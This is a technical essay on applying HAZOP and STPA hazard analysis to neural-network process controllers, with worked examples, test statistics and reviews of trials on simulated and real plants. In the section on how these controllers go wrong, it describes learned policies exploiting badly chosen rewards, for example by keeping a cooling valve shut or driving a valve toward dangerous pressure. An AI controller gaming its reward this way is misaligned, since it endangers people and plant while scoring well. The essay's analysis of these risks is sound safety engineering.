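Most of these questions concern something that has broken. The high, low and frozen signals of the ordinary worksheet are there too, among Seqwater's guidewords for a control loop. Only a few concern a controller that is working as written, and those are the ones that would have helped with the reactor. Hydro Tasmania lists a frozen output under equipment failures, but the reactor's outputs froze by design. The HSE's question about the phases of operation would have come closer. So would reading the documents that Seqwater wants in the room, which include a description of the control functions and a cause and effect diagram, normally a chart of which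 outputs each signal triggers. A process engineer who read there that every fault holds every output could have objected within a minute. (A later method, STPA, starts from control actions that are unsafe in context, whether or not anything has failed.)

### A controller with no program to read

The objection would have been quick because the rule was a single sentence that covered every fault at every moment. Jones, who worked for the HSE, saw in about 1991 that this might not last. Engineers could, in theory, follow a conventional program through its ladder logic, a notation that resembles an electrical wiring diagram. Jones thought expert systems and other forms of artificial intelligence would bring more uncertainty, and he mentioned with some sarcasm the promise of "neural computers" that could think for themselves.

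The team can answer Kletz's question exactly for a neural controller, but only for one set of readings at a time. If the team supplies twenty readings, an engineer can run the trained network and report the three valve positions it produces. The same readings will normally give the same positions. But the thousands of numbers inside the network contain no rule like "on any fault, hold all outputs" that a process engineer could read and reject.

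Learned controllers differ from older ones in degree. A large conventional program is also hard to follow, and Brazendale considers it impossible to test a computer-based system fully. Engineers also have to run an MPC controller to find out its next move, though they can at least read its process model and limits.

The closest thing a network has to a written instruction is the score it was trained to maximise. A team should look at this score, because one that rewards throughput and has no penalty for high pressure is a bad sign. But the score describes only what the designers wanted. A team that concludes from it that the controller will keep the pressure down is treating the network as a black box in Kletz's sense. Kletz ended his article with the reminder that "a computer can do only what you tell it to do", but nobody has told a trained network what to do about a false oil signal unless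 its training included that case.

### What simulation can answer

With no program to read, the team can use a simulator to address Kletz's question of what the computer will do. An engineer connects the network to a model of the plant, introduces a deviation, and records how the valves, pressures and temperatures respond. Testing three ways for each of 20 measurements to fail, in each of five operating phases, takes 300 runs. If each run covers eight hours of plant time and the simulator is a hundred times faster than the plant, one computer finishes them in a day.

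Simulation can also cover more cases than a HAZOP team has time for. Simulating the simultaneous failure of both measurements in each of the 190 pairs takes 8,550 runs, or about a day on 30 computers. The team then has results for some of the cases it would otherwise have left out as double jeopardy. The engineer can also start the same fault at every minute of a batch. If the reactor's designers had done this with the low oil signal, they would have found the dangerous few minutes after the catalyst went in. When the company retrains the network, it can repeat all the runs without calling a meeting.

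The tests can even say something about frequency. Suppose an engineer draws $N$ upsets at random from those the plant is likely to see, and the controller handles all of them safely. If its true chance of a dangerous response is $p$ per upset, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

as the highest value that is still plausible at 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean runs, $p$ is probably below one in a thousand. On a plant with 20 upsets a year, that would mean fewer than 0.02 dangerous responses a year. IEC 61511 would still not allow an analyst to assume much better than 0.1 for an ordinary control system, but the team would have some evidence about this controller to set beside the convention.

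All of this depends on choosing the right upsets. The engineer draws them from a list that someone has to write, and a false signal from a gearbox is easy to leave off when the subject is the reactor's temperature. The list also cannot cover every combination of measurements. Twenty measurements with ten possible values each make $10^{20}$ combinations, and a computer trying a million a second would need about three million years to get through them. Mathematical proofs can sometimes cover a whole range of inputs to a network at once, but someone must first specify which outputs would be wrong, and for the cooling water that depends on the phase of the batch.

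The simulator may also be wrong, and its errors are hardest to detect when the network was trained on it. If the model leaves out foaming, for example, the network's training included no level readings distorted by foam, and no test on that model will show how the network responds to them. Testing on a second model, built by other people, reduces the problem. Engineers can also feed the network recorded plant data and compare its outputs with what the operators did. This tests the network on real readings, but cannot show how the plant would have responded to the network's own control actions.

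A team therefore learns from simulation only what the controller did in the cases somebody tried. For other cases, it needs the independent back-up systems that Kletz also advises, so his view leads to the same trips and relief valves as the any-output assumption. A second copy of the network would not count as independent, because it would make the same mistake on the same readings. The HSE warns that duplicate control processors that check each other are "extremely vulnerable" to common mode failure.

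Part of the controller is still readable, because ordinary software usually surrounds a neural network. This software checks whether each reading is in range, limits the outputs, and determines what happens when a check fails or the power returns. Most of the CHAZOP questions about signals, power and restarts concern this code, and an engineer can answer them by reading it. The team should look closely at what the code does when it rejects a reading. An obvious choice is to hold the last outputs and call the operator, which is the rule the reactor's programmers wrote. Before accepting this rule, the team has to ask, for each phase of the operation, whether the plant is safe with all of the controller's valves held still.

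## The view that hazards should be traced to unsafe control actions

Whether a plant is safe with its valves held still depends on what it is doing at the time, and it can be unsafe even when nothing has broken. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, bases a method of analysis on such questions. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she argues that analysis should not start with a list of failures when a computer runs the process, because software seldom fails.

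### Software that works as intended

Valves wear out and transmitters drift, but a program keeps doing what its developers built it to do unless the computer running it breaks, which is now rare. According to Leveson, most losses involving software come from errors in the requirements. The developers either assumed something false about the plant or the software, or did not provide for a state that the plant got into.

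Leveson and Stephanopoulos (2014), in *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety*, argue for this view using Kletz's overheated reactor. They conclude that more reliable components would not have prevented the accident, because every component worked as specified. This overlooks the false oil signal. They also object to the boxes marked "Software Fails" that analysts draw in fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of failures. They call these boxes useless and misleading. Software is a design, such as the logic of a multivariable controller, and they ask what it could mean for a design to fail.

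When a HAZOP team writes "fails low" on a worksheet, it means that the valve goes to the wrong position. The team doesn't need a theory of software to write this, so this part of the dispute is mostly about words. The more substantial objection is that "fails low" gives the position of the valve but not the state of the plant. Leveson and Stephanopoulos consider it meaningless to call a valve safe without information about the context in which it operates.

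Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a unit after a catalyst change and warming the reactors with ethylbenzene. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst, which everyone had believed impossible, and gave off gas. Meanwhile, the liquid in a separation vessel rose too high, and an automatic system closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out, which also trapped the gas. The pressure then rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded. Leveson points out that the protective equipment worked as designed.

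The accident is evidence against the view that relief valves and trips make it unnecessary to understand the controls, because a trip helped to cause it and the relief was too small. It is weaker evidence for her method, because an STPA team that shared the belief about ethylbenzene would also have missed the reaction. That team might still have asked when closing the flare line would be dangerous, but a HAZOP team could reach the same question by considering "no flow" in that line.

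A learned controller fits Leveson's description only in part. It doesn't wear out, but it also doesn't do "exactly what the developers intended", because they never chose its individual responses. Her other category, plant states that nobody provided for, is much closer. (She mentions AI only in passing, as something that will worsen the problems operators already have with automation.)

### The four steps of STPA

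Leveson's method is called system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA. It treats an accident as a loss of control over the plant, whether or not a component has failed. Rodríguez and Díaz, in *System theory based hazard analysis applied to the process industry* (2016), apply it to a batch reactor that makes a polymer. Two feeds enter the vessel: the monomer, which is the raw material, and an initiator, which starts the reaction. The reaction gives off heat, and a temperature controller removes it by opening a valve on the cooling water. For this reactor, the four steps go as follows:

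1. The team defines the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is an explosion and the hazard is too high a temperature.
2. It draws the control structure, a diagram of every controller, human or automatic, with the commands each one sends and the feedback it receives. Each controller also has a process model, its internal picture of the state of the plant. In software this may be a few variables, and in an operator it is a mental model.
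3. It goes through the commands one at a time and asks in what circumstances each would be unsafe. The results are called unsafe control actions.
4. It looks for scenarios that would explain each unsafe action. The control rule may be wrong, the process model may no longer match the plant, a reading may arrive late, the valve may not obey, or a second controller may send a conflicting command.

In the fourth step, broken equipment is one explanation among several. The method's manual, the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), therefore keeps component failures in the analysis and adds other causes.

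In the third step, the team considers four forms of unsafe control action. A controller may fail to give a command that the situation requires, or may give one that is unsafe in that situation. It may give the right command too early, too late or in the wrong order. It may also stop a command too soon or continue it too long.

### One cooling valve

Here are the four forms applied to the polymer reactor's cooling valve, each next to the closest entry on an ordinary worksheet. "High" and "low" refer to the controller's output, and the valve opens as the output rises.

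| Form | Unsafe action | Closest usual entry |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The controller leaves the valve shut after the monomer and initiator have gone in | Fails low, or frozen |
| Given wrongly | It closes the valve, or opens it too little, while the reaction is giving off heat | Fails low |
| Wrong timing | It opens the valve as far as it should, but ten minutes late | None |
| Wrong order | It starts the feeds before the cooling (if it also moves the feed valves) | None |
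| Stopped too soon | It cuts the cooling when the temperature returns to setpoint, with monomer still to react | None |
| Carried on too long | It overcools the reactor while monomer keeps flowing in | Fails high, probably marked as safe |

The first two rows add nothing to a competent HAZOP. The next three are new descriptions, because the output does not stick in any of them, but they may not lead to new consequences. Cooling that arrives ten minutes late normally does less harm than cooling that never arrives, so a team that has protected the reactor against a shut valve has usually covered late cooling too.

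The last row is more troublesome. In a cold reactor the monomer reacts slowly, so it accumulates. In an invented example, a full charge of monomer reacting all at once without cooling would heat the contents by 150 degrees, and a high-temperature trip shuts both feeds. If the cooling valve is shut from the start, the monomer reacts almost as fast as it enters. When the trip acts, perhaps 5% of the charge is still unreacted, which can add another 7.5 degrees. But if the controller overcools the reactor for an hour and then closes the valve, 40% of the charge may still be unreacted when the trip acts. That monomer can add another 60 degrees, and shutting the feeds does not prevent this.

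A worksheet with one row for the valve open and one for the valve shut could list both as safe and still miss the dangerous case, where the valve is first open and then shut. An ordinary PID loop can produce this sequence, for instance if a transmitter reads high for an hour and someone then corrects it, so a team has reason to ask about duration even in a plant without a neural network.

Rodríguez and Díaz miss this case themselves. They found the standard forms better suited to on/off commands, so they describe the valve as giving the right flow, more, less or none. This is sensible for a control valve, but their table has no entries for timing or duration and marks extra cooling as safe in every row.

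Their table is better on context. It combines four states of the cooling valve with four states of each feed:

$$4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64 \text{ rows.}$$

Only 18 are hazardous, all of them with too little cooling, or none, while both feeds are flowing. The authors take from this not only the hazard but a remedy, which is to shut the feeds when cooling is lost. A HAZOP of the cooling line would simply have recorded "no flow" as leading to high temperature. (The remedy works only if little monomer has accumulated, for the reason above.)

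The full table can be too large to write out. In their second example, a single reactor with five control valves, they count 243 cases and say that the analysis will need automation. If a neural controller reads twenty measurements and moves three valves, and each of these 23 variables has four states, the table has $4^{23}$ rows, or about 70 trillion. The analyst therefore has to combine rows into rules, such as "while there is monomer left to react, the cooling must be able to remove the heat". Writing such rules takes the same knowledge of the process that a good HAZOP team has.

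### The fertilizer plant

Leveson concedes that HAZOP is a very powerful method and that it looks at deviations as well as failures. Her evidence that it still misses important causes comes mainly from Jamal and colleagues' 2022 study of a fertilizer plant, which she considers the most scientific comparison of the two methods.

The study concerned a unit for removing carbon dioxide, with both automatic and human controls. Before the plant started up, an experienced team carried out a HAZOP, and independent reviewers checked the results for gaps. The HAZOP led to 436 actions, most of them about things such as interlocks, alarms, control actions and procedures. After start-up, the plant had a hydrogen fire. One contributing cause was that there was no requirement to cut off the seal gas supply when the methanator tripped. A methanator is a reactor that uses hydrogen to turn the last traces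 of carbon oxides into methane, and seal gas generally stops process gas from leaking out around moving parts. None of the 436 actions covered the missing requirement.

A second team then analysed the same unit with STPA. Its members did not know about the fire and had only the design information that existed before start-up. The team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, took less than half the time and was less familiar with the plant, though it could ask questions that arose from the analysis. According to Leveson, the team identified the causes of the incident and the corrective actions that resulted from the incident.

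STPA would class the missing cut-off as a command not given. The usual HAZOP entries would not easily have led the team to it. A row for the seal gas valve failing open would have given the right valve position, but someone would also have had to consider the valve being open during a methanator trip. Many teams would have dismissed that combination as double jeopardy, even though without the cut-off the valve would be open during every trip.

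The result is impressive, but the choice of plant favoured STPA. The plant had already had an incident that its HAZOP missed, so the comparison could only test whether STPA would do better. Choosing a plant this way excludes those where a HAZOP prevented an incident. A fairer test would take a sample of plants without regard to their incident history, run both methods on each, and wait to see what incidents occurred.

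There are smaller doubts about the study too. It covers one unit on one plant, and Thomas, who wrote the STPA manual with Leveson, is one of its authors. The organisers knew about the fire, and if the people who answered the STPA team's questions knew as well, they could have given hints unintentionally, even while keeping to the old documents. Leveson does not say how many recommendations the STPA team made in total, or how many of the HAZOP's 436 actions the team missed. The study does show that a well-reviewed HAZOP by an experienced team can overlook a command that the design lacks, and that a small team can find it by going through the commands, but it can't show how often either happens.

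Other evidence is limited. Thomas also described a blind test of STPA on a turbine's flow control system in slides published by the American nuclear regulator, the NRC (2018). An aviation comparison applied STPA to a worked example from an industry standard. Ladkin (2014), in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, was wary of generalising from it, although he agreed that the traditional methods need improvement. Leveson finds most published comparisons poor. She says HAZOP teams are usually expert while STPA teams are often beginners, which would bias the results against STPA.

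### What the guidewords already reach

That last criticism could be made of *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023), in which three researchers applied STPA and two applied HAZOP to a planned fleet of driverless vehicles that would share a port's roads with trucks and pedestrians. Only one of the three STPA researchers had used the method before. The two teams took about the same time and found mostly similar scenarios, including commands that came late or in the wrong order.

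Heikkilä and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between STPA's four forms and the HAZOP guidewords. For the cooling valve, "no" and "less" cover the first two rows of the table. "Early" and "late", which are among the examples in the international HAZOP standard, cover the wrong timing. "Reverse" covers a valve that moves the wrong way. The team may also add its own guidewords if it does so before the study begins.

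None of the seven guidewords that Primatech lists for a process plant concerns time. A team that uses only those will ask about no cooling and less cooling, but will consider late cooling only if someone happens to raise it. This omission matters in every phase of a batch reactor's operation. It may never matter on a continuous plant, although a controller that decides for itself when to move each valve brings some of the same difficulty there.

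In some cases HAZOP guidewords identify hazards that STPA misses. Rodríguez and Díaz compare the two methods on an oil vaporiser, a heater that boils oil, which the HAZOP standard uses as an example. Both methods identified low oil flow as a concern. But applying "other than" to the oil line also makes the team ask what happens if water comes down the pipe. The STPA table had no place for this because no one issues commands for water, and Rodríguez and Díaz suggest adding it as a separate hazard. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in the *STPA Handbook* that in every comparison STPA has found all the scenarios the older methods found, and many more. Heikkilä and colleagues remark that the handbook gives no direct references for this claim.

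They do see one real difference. A HAZOP team looks for departures from the design intent and so assumes that the intent itself is safe, as Feltoe's teams do. With STPA, the team can ask whether a system that does what its designers wanted could still cause harm.

How much this matters in practice is debatable. A HAZOP team could have listed the computer's hold rule as a cause of "less cooling flow" on Kletz's reactor if it had a reason to look at the program, and a CHAZOP provides one. STPA's advantage is that it requires the team to go through every command of every controller, so it doesn't depend on someone remembering to ask.

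Neither method gives a frequency. Heikkilä and colleagues describe both as qualitative, and Leveson rejects the usual definition of risk as probability and severity, defining it instead by how well the controls enforce the limits on the plant. A company that uses LOPA will still want a frequency for each cause, which a list of unsafe control actions doesn't provide.

### STPA for a trained policy

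The first three steps of STPA can be done without looking inside the controller. Whether late cooling is dangerous depends on the reactor, so the answer is the same for a PID loop, an operator or a neural network. In the fourth step, the team asks why the controller would act unsafely, which is harder to answer for a trained network. In a conventional program, an engineer can look for a faulty rule or a variable that no longer matches the plant. A trained network may contain something like a process model, but it has no variable labelled "monomer remaining" to check.

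In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapt the method to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. They define losses and hazards as usual, but divide the task into phases instead of drawing a control diagram, because they cannot split the network into parts. They train the network on the whole task, then test it on each phase separately. They look for the four forms of unsafe action in the recorded behaviour and search for the conditions behind them by adding disturbances (noisy or delayed sensors, slow actuators and wind). They use the findings to limit where the controller may operate and to change its training, then repeat the cycle.

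They tried this on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. The network trained for 20 million time steps, and the published results cover one phase, flying around an obstacle. The drone was supposed to stay at least 0.25 metres from everything. It succeeded on every flight in still air and in a light breeze of 2.25 metres per second. At 4.5 metres per second it succeeded 95% of the time, at 9 metres per second 55%, and at 18 metres per second 40%. With a cluster of three trees instead of one, and no wind, it succeeded 90% of the time. The authors attribute most of the failures to actions that were too weak or too strong.

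They conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second. Their own evidence makes this hard to accept. They had defined coming too close to an obstacle as a hazard, and the drone did so even in still air, on flights they counted as successes. The tests were also small, with 20 flights in each main scenario. Not every flight at 4.5 metres per second succeeded, and even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of about 14%, by the formula for clean runs.

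The study is more useful as a demonstration of the procedure. Testing one phase at a time exposed the weakness in wind, which an average score over whole missions might have hidden. But the authors acknowledge that they can find only statistical links between conditions and failures, that they may miss rare cases, and that all their findings depend on the simulator. They planned to retrain the drone in stronger winds and with a penalty for flying too close, but left the results to later work. It is therefore not known whether the cycle made this controller safer, or whether the retraining created new unsafe actions while removing the old ones.

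The drone and a plant also differ in what counts as an action. Senczyszyn and colleagues treat a failure of "obstacle avoidance" as the unsafe action, which results from many rotor commands together, and do not analyse the commands individually. For a controller with three valves, the equivalent would be something like a failure to keep the reactor cool, and a team could find that the network fails at this without knowing which valve was at fault. If the team instead analysed each valve separately, it could miss three positions that are acceptable individually but dangerous together.

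For a process plant, the most practical use of STPA may be to tell the simulation what to look for. An unsafe control action supplies the definition of a wrong output that such tests need. For the polymer reactor, the rule could be that once the temperature $T$ has reached its working value $T_w$,

$$Q_c(v) \ge Q_r,$$

where $Q_c(v)$ is the heat that the cooling can remove with the valve at position $v$, and $Q_r$ is the heat coming from the reaction. A second rule would limit the amount of unreacted monomer, to deal with overcooling. On the real plant nobody measures $Q_r$ or the unreacted monomer directly, but the simulator calculates both at every step. An engineer can have it flag each moment when the network breaks either rule, including those where the temperature still looks normal and a test for high temperature alone would have recorded a success.

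## How a neural controller with several outputs can go wrong

A simulator can flag when a network breaks a safety rule, but a team will choose better tests if it has some idea why a network would break one. Most of the reasons, such as a faulty transmitter or an inaccurate model, are familiar from other controllers. The effect at the valves is less familiar, because one error can move several valves at once, each to a position it often takes in normal operation.

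### Two readings and two valves

A neural controller $u = \pi(x)$ computes its valve positions $u$ from its readings $x$ in layers. Each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of the readings, using its own weights, and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative number with zero. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results, and the last layer produces the valve positions. Designers often let all the outputs share the earlier layers. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark based on the liquid cooling of the Frontier supercomputer, includes a "multihead" policy for a group of valves. "Multihead" normally means that each output has its own final layer on top of shared earlier layers.

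This example uses an invented network with two shared units, small enough to work through by hand. The network controls a steam-heated vessel. Its inputs are the level reading $x_1$ and the temperature reading $x_2$, both as percentages of their range. Its outputs set the outlet valve $v_1$ and the steam valve $v_2$.

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 60), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2 + 40)$$

$$v_1 = 0.75\,h_1 + 0.5\,h_2, \qquad v_2 = 0.25\,h_1 + 0.75\,h_2$$

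Around normal conditions this is a reasonable controller. A higher level opens the outlet and adds steam, because there is more liquid to heat, and a higher temperature cuts the steam. Now suppose the level transmitter sticks at 70 while the true level is 50:

| Situation | Level reading | Temperature reading | $h_1$, $h_2$ | Outlet valve | Steam valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 50 | 40, 40 | 50% | 40% |
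| Level reading sticks | 70 | 50 | 60, 60 | 75% | 60% |
| Later, with the liquid hotter | 70 | 90 | 100, 20 | 85% | 40% |

Both valves have moved to the right positions for a vessel that really is at 70%, so neither would look odd on a screen. But the vessel is draining while extra steam heats what is left in it. The controller doesn't respond to the falling level because the level reading is stuck. The temperature reading still works, but it has to climb to 90 before the steam valve is back at its usual 40%.

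With two separate PID loops, the same fault would open only the outlet valve, and the temperature loop would cut the steam as the liquid warmed. So a team that copies its old row for the level transmitter will leave out half of what the network does. (Whether the two moves together are worse than either alone depends on the plant, and whether they count as one failure depends on the team's rules.)

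While both units are above zero, four numbers determine how the toy network responds: each extra point of level opens the outlet by 1.25 points and the steam valve by 1, and each extra point of temperature opens the outlet by 0.25 and closes the steam valve by 0.5. A conventional multivariable controller could use the same four numbers and would make the same mistake. An engineer only has to read these numbers once in a linear controller, because they are fixed, but in a neural network they change whenever a unit reaches zero, and a real network may have hundreds of units.

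### Where the wrong outputs come from

A range check on each reading would not have caught the stuck transmitter, because 70% is an acceptable level. Even accurate readings may not give the controller enough information. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists observability among the open problems, because sensors do not always capture the whole state of a process. If two reactors show the same temperature but one holds far more unreacted monomer, a network that receives only the current temperature will treat them identically.

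A neural controller can also go wrong in conditions outside its training data, since training adjusts a network only where there are data. Suppose the toy network's training data included no cases of a low level with a high temperature. At a level reading of 30, the steam valve correctly closes to 10% as the temperature reading rises to 70. Above 70, $h_2$ is zero and the valve wrongly starts to open again, reaching 15% at a reading of 90. The valve moves smoothly and stays well within its range, so no signal check would detect the error.

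Bloor and colleagues tested a milder case on a simulated reactor with two outputs, the coolant temperature and the feed rate. They trained networks to hold the product concentration at setpoints from 0.1 to 0.8, then started a test at 0.075. A network that set the outputs directly scored −2.08 (closer to zero is better), a fixed PID controller scored −1.77, and a network that adjusted the constants of PID controllers scored −1.33. They also changed the feed concentration, which the controllers could not measure. The direct network scored −1.76 and the network that adjusted PID constants scored −1.38. The direct network tracked the setpoint poorly before and after the change.

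They attribute this to conditions outside the training data, but the test value of 1.75 lay between the training values of 1.6 and 1.9. A more likely explanation is that the direct network had no equivalent of PID's integral term, which keeps adjusting the output until the error is gone. Without it, a network can settle at a steady offset. But when the setpoint moved to the very top of the reactor's range, the fixed PID controller and the original PID-based network both became unstable, and only a network retrained on that region worked.

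If a controller is trained on a simulator that differs from the plant, it may set the valves wrongly in the same way every day, with no moment of failure for anyone to notice. *From Data to Valves* describes a hotel cooling policy that was first trained on a simulator that looked up the seven most similar moments in the building's records. In those records, chilled-water valves are open when rooms are hot, because the old controller opened them for that reason. On some units, the simulator reproduced this correlation instead of the cooling that an open valve causes. On most units, moving the valve had no effect in the simulator. The designers added corrections based on physics, and later abandoned the simulator. MPC has a similar weakness, since its performance can degrade badly when its process model is wrong (Brandner and Lucia, *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning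 for Safe and Interpretable Control*).

A network can also do well at the wrong task if its designers chose the reward badly. In the hotel system, the score for an air-handling unit gives comfort a weight of 0.4 and energy a weight of 0.6. The penalty for discomfort stops growing once the temperature is 2 °C off, so discomfort can never lower the score by more than 0.4. If saving energy could raise the score by more than that, the best policy would be to keep the valve shut however hot the room became. The designers saw this danger and gave no bonus for using less energy than the target. A score for a chemical reactor with a capped penalty for high pressure could have the same flaw, and the controller would then move the valve steadily to a dangerous position even though no equipment had failed.

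An MPC controller can also have a poor objective, but its designers write the plant's limits as separate constraints, which the controller checks at each step. In reinforcement learning, designers mostly turn the limits into penalties, which other rewards can outweigh.

Valves also have limits. If the level transmitter in the toy example fails at 100, the network outputs 112.5% for the outlet valve and 90% for the steam valve. The outlet valve stops at 100%, but the steam valve still goes to 90%, as if the outlet valve had reached 112.5%. PID controllers have a similar problem called windup, in which the integral term keeps growing while the valve sits at its limit and then takes a long time to fall back. MPC is less affected because it includes the limits in its calculation.

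*From Data to Valves* limits each valve to moving at most 10 percentage points every five minutes, so a wrong output takes 50 minutes to fully open a shut valve. This gives people time to respond, but doesn't change where the valve ends up. When a controller has several valves, a speed limit can also make some reach their targets before others, and the plant then passes through combinations of valve positions that the network never output.

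Finally, the same readings may produce different valve positions after an update. In the second version of the hotel system, the policy learns every night at 2 a.m., making up to 10,000 small adjustments. Training penalizes large departures from the policy in use, and a program then scores the new policy on Sundays held back from training. If the new policy passes, it replaces the old one without a restart. Engineers can restore the old policy by copying a file. These precautions are sensible, but ordinary Sundays probably contain few of the faults that a HAZOP team worries about.

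A controller that keeps learning can also learn from a faulty sensor, so the fault can still affect it after the sensor is repaired. The hotel system's temperature forecaster, which learns continuously, has five checks against this. A wrong reading that looks reasonable still passes them, though they limit how much it can change the network. The designers expect later good readings to undo the damage.

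Conventional multivariable controllers share much of this list:

| Cause | What the valves do | Does conventional MPC share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor error | Several move together to plausible positions | Yes |
| Conditions outside the training data | They move too far, too little or the wrong way, with no fault signal | Partly. Its model may be wrong there too, but engineers can inspect the model |
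| Simulator differs from plant | They are wrong in the same way every day | Yes, through its process model |
| Badly chosen reward | They settle at a position that scores well, such as shut | Partly. The objective may be wrong, but the limits are separate |
| Saturation | One stops at its limit while the others carry on | Less, because it calculates with the limits |
| Retraining | The same readings give new positions | Only when engineers refit the model or retune it |

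So a team that already has MPC on its plant, and records its failure as "fails high" or "fails low", may have been missing some of these failures for years. A neural network makes the problem worse, mainly because nobody can look up the direction of each response in advance and because its designers may replace it as often as every night.

### Tests on simulated plants

Brandner and Lucia reported the most discouraging results. They trained 288 networks to run a simulated polymer reactor directly. Each network set the feed rate and the temperatures of the water entering the jacket and an external heat exchanger. One of the plant's limits was on the temperature the reactor would reach if all its unreacted monomer reacted without cooling, which is the danger in an overcooled reactor.

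The networks then had to run 50 batches from new starting conditions. Only 58 of the 288 finished all 50 within five hours each, and only two of those broke limits in fewer than 5% of the recorded states. The best broke them in 1.54%, or about six times per batch, although breaking a limit was heavily penalized in training. When the networks instead set the parameters of a fixed recipe and its PID controllers, the best ones broke no limits.

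No sensor failed in these tests, and the networks had trained on the same simulated plant, so a real plant would have been harder. But most of the 288 networks were poor controllers that no company would install, and a team with more time for tuning might have done better. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a well-trained network fails, though it is good evidence that a penalty in the score does not guarantee that a network respects a limit.

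Braniff and Tian (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)*, simulated a reactor based on a real accident, in which a second reaction runs away at high temperature. The controller had one output, for cooling, and had to keep the reactor below 480 K. In two runs of a standard learning algorithm, the reactor exceeded the limit once and nine times during 50 practice episodes. They also built a network that began as an exact copy of an MPC controller, and then trained it further. With this network, the reactor never exceeded the limit. Training reduced the average control cost in ten test episodes slightly, from 94.3 to 92.2, but four of the ten got very slightly worse. Retraining can therefore improve the average while worsening the response in particular cases, which are what a HAZOP examines.

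In *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Zhuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a mismatch between model and plant. They trained a policy to control one cooling valve on a simulated reactor of 7.08 cubic metres, moved it to one of 6.90 cubic metres, and let it continue learning. It did better than a policy trained from scratch, and they conclude that such a policy can be "safely fine-tuned online". That conclusion is too strong, because the two reactors differed in volume by only 2.5%, and the score included only valve opening and reactant concentration, with no temperature limit for the policy to break.

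A more promising design limits the network's error in advance. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), a network copies an MPC controller built to tolerate disturbances, with a certified bound on how far their outputs can differ. On a simulated reactor at constant temperature, the network stayed within the bound in all 16,000 evaluations and broke no limits, while running about 35 times faster than the original. The bound is more useful to a HAZOP team than a good test score, because it does not depend on testing the right case. But it only compares the two controllers on the same readings, so a stuck transmitter can make both outputs wrong. An error in the process model can do the same if it is larger than the designers allowed for.

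Learned controllers are not always more fragile than conventional ones. In *Deep reinforcement learning in applied control*, Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2026) compared four learning algorithms with a standard linear controller on a range of control problems, including an underwater vehicle and a small drone. When they combined actuator limits with dynamics that were missing from the model, the linear controller became unstable, but all four learned controllers stayed stable. However, none of the problems involved a process plant, and the linear controller used the same tuning weights throughout, whereas an engineer responsible for one plant would tune it for that plant.

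Tests with faulty sensors, which matter most for the usual HAZOP rows, are harder to find. In *MPC–Reinforcement Learning Framework for Furnace Temperature Control* (2026), Amna still described persistent sensor bias in industrial furnace control as a problem nobody had studied. Felipe Montana and colleagues trained a policy on a simplified model of a submarine reactor's cooling loop, with faults that set off further faults, and checked how sensitive the policy was to errors in the model. They also fitted a simpler, readable model to the policy's behaviour. A HAZOP team could use such a model in place of the missing program, as long as the team remembers that it only approximates the policy.

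### Real plants

Evidence from real equipment is more encouraging, but much of it concerns energy savings, and not every system controlled the equipment. The hotel policy has run only in "shadow mode" on 104 units, where the software records the policy's outputs while the old controller operates the valves. This can reveal strange outputs on real readings but not how the building would have responded to them, and the designers do not claim comfort or energy results.

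*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a learned agent that controlled cooling equipment in two commercial buildings. The agent chose setpoints and switched equipment on and off, and the ordinary program took over again whenever the agent had no safe action left. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites energy savings of 14–21% from another learned controller in a working data centre. Those savings are averages, mostly over normal days, so they provide almost no evidence of how the controller handles faults.

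A trial in a beverage factory is closer to what a HAZOP team would want. *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Fault-Tolerant Control* (2025) describes several learned agents that run a cleaning system, which handles harsh chemicals and must keep the flow at or above 1.5 litres a second. The designers trained the agents in simulation, and the agents kept 85–92% of their simulated performance on the plant without further adjustment. Between July and December 2025, the designers ran at least 37 stress tests and hundreds of production cycles on three pipe layouts, with no safety violations. By the earlier formula for runs without a failure, 37 tests without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of about 8% per test, assuming the tests were a fair sample of the upsets that will occur at the plant.

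### The butadiene column

The longest record comes from a distillation column that purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. JSR ran the plant at the time of the first trial. Most of the process was already automatic, but operators still adjusted two valves at this column about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible, and conventional control had not fully solved the problem. The company chose this column because it did not want to replace controllers that already worked well.

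Control Global reports that the plant's engineers and Yokogawa built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller on it. They then examined the controller's behaviour and went back to training if a response was hard to explain. For the next six months the controller only made recommendations. Operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.

The controller took over the valves on 17 January 2022 and ran them for 35 days with no operator intervention and no off-specification product. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Yokogawa, JSR use AI to autonomously control a chemical plant* mentions rain and snow among the disturbances, because sudden changes in air temperature can upset the column. Over the following year the controller handled seasonal swings of about 40 °C and daily changes in the feed, and used about 40% less steam than manual control. It has now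 been in service for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, and the company attributes no problems to the model.

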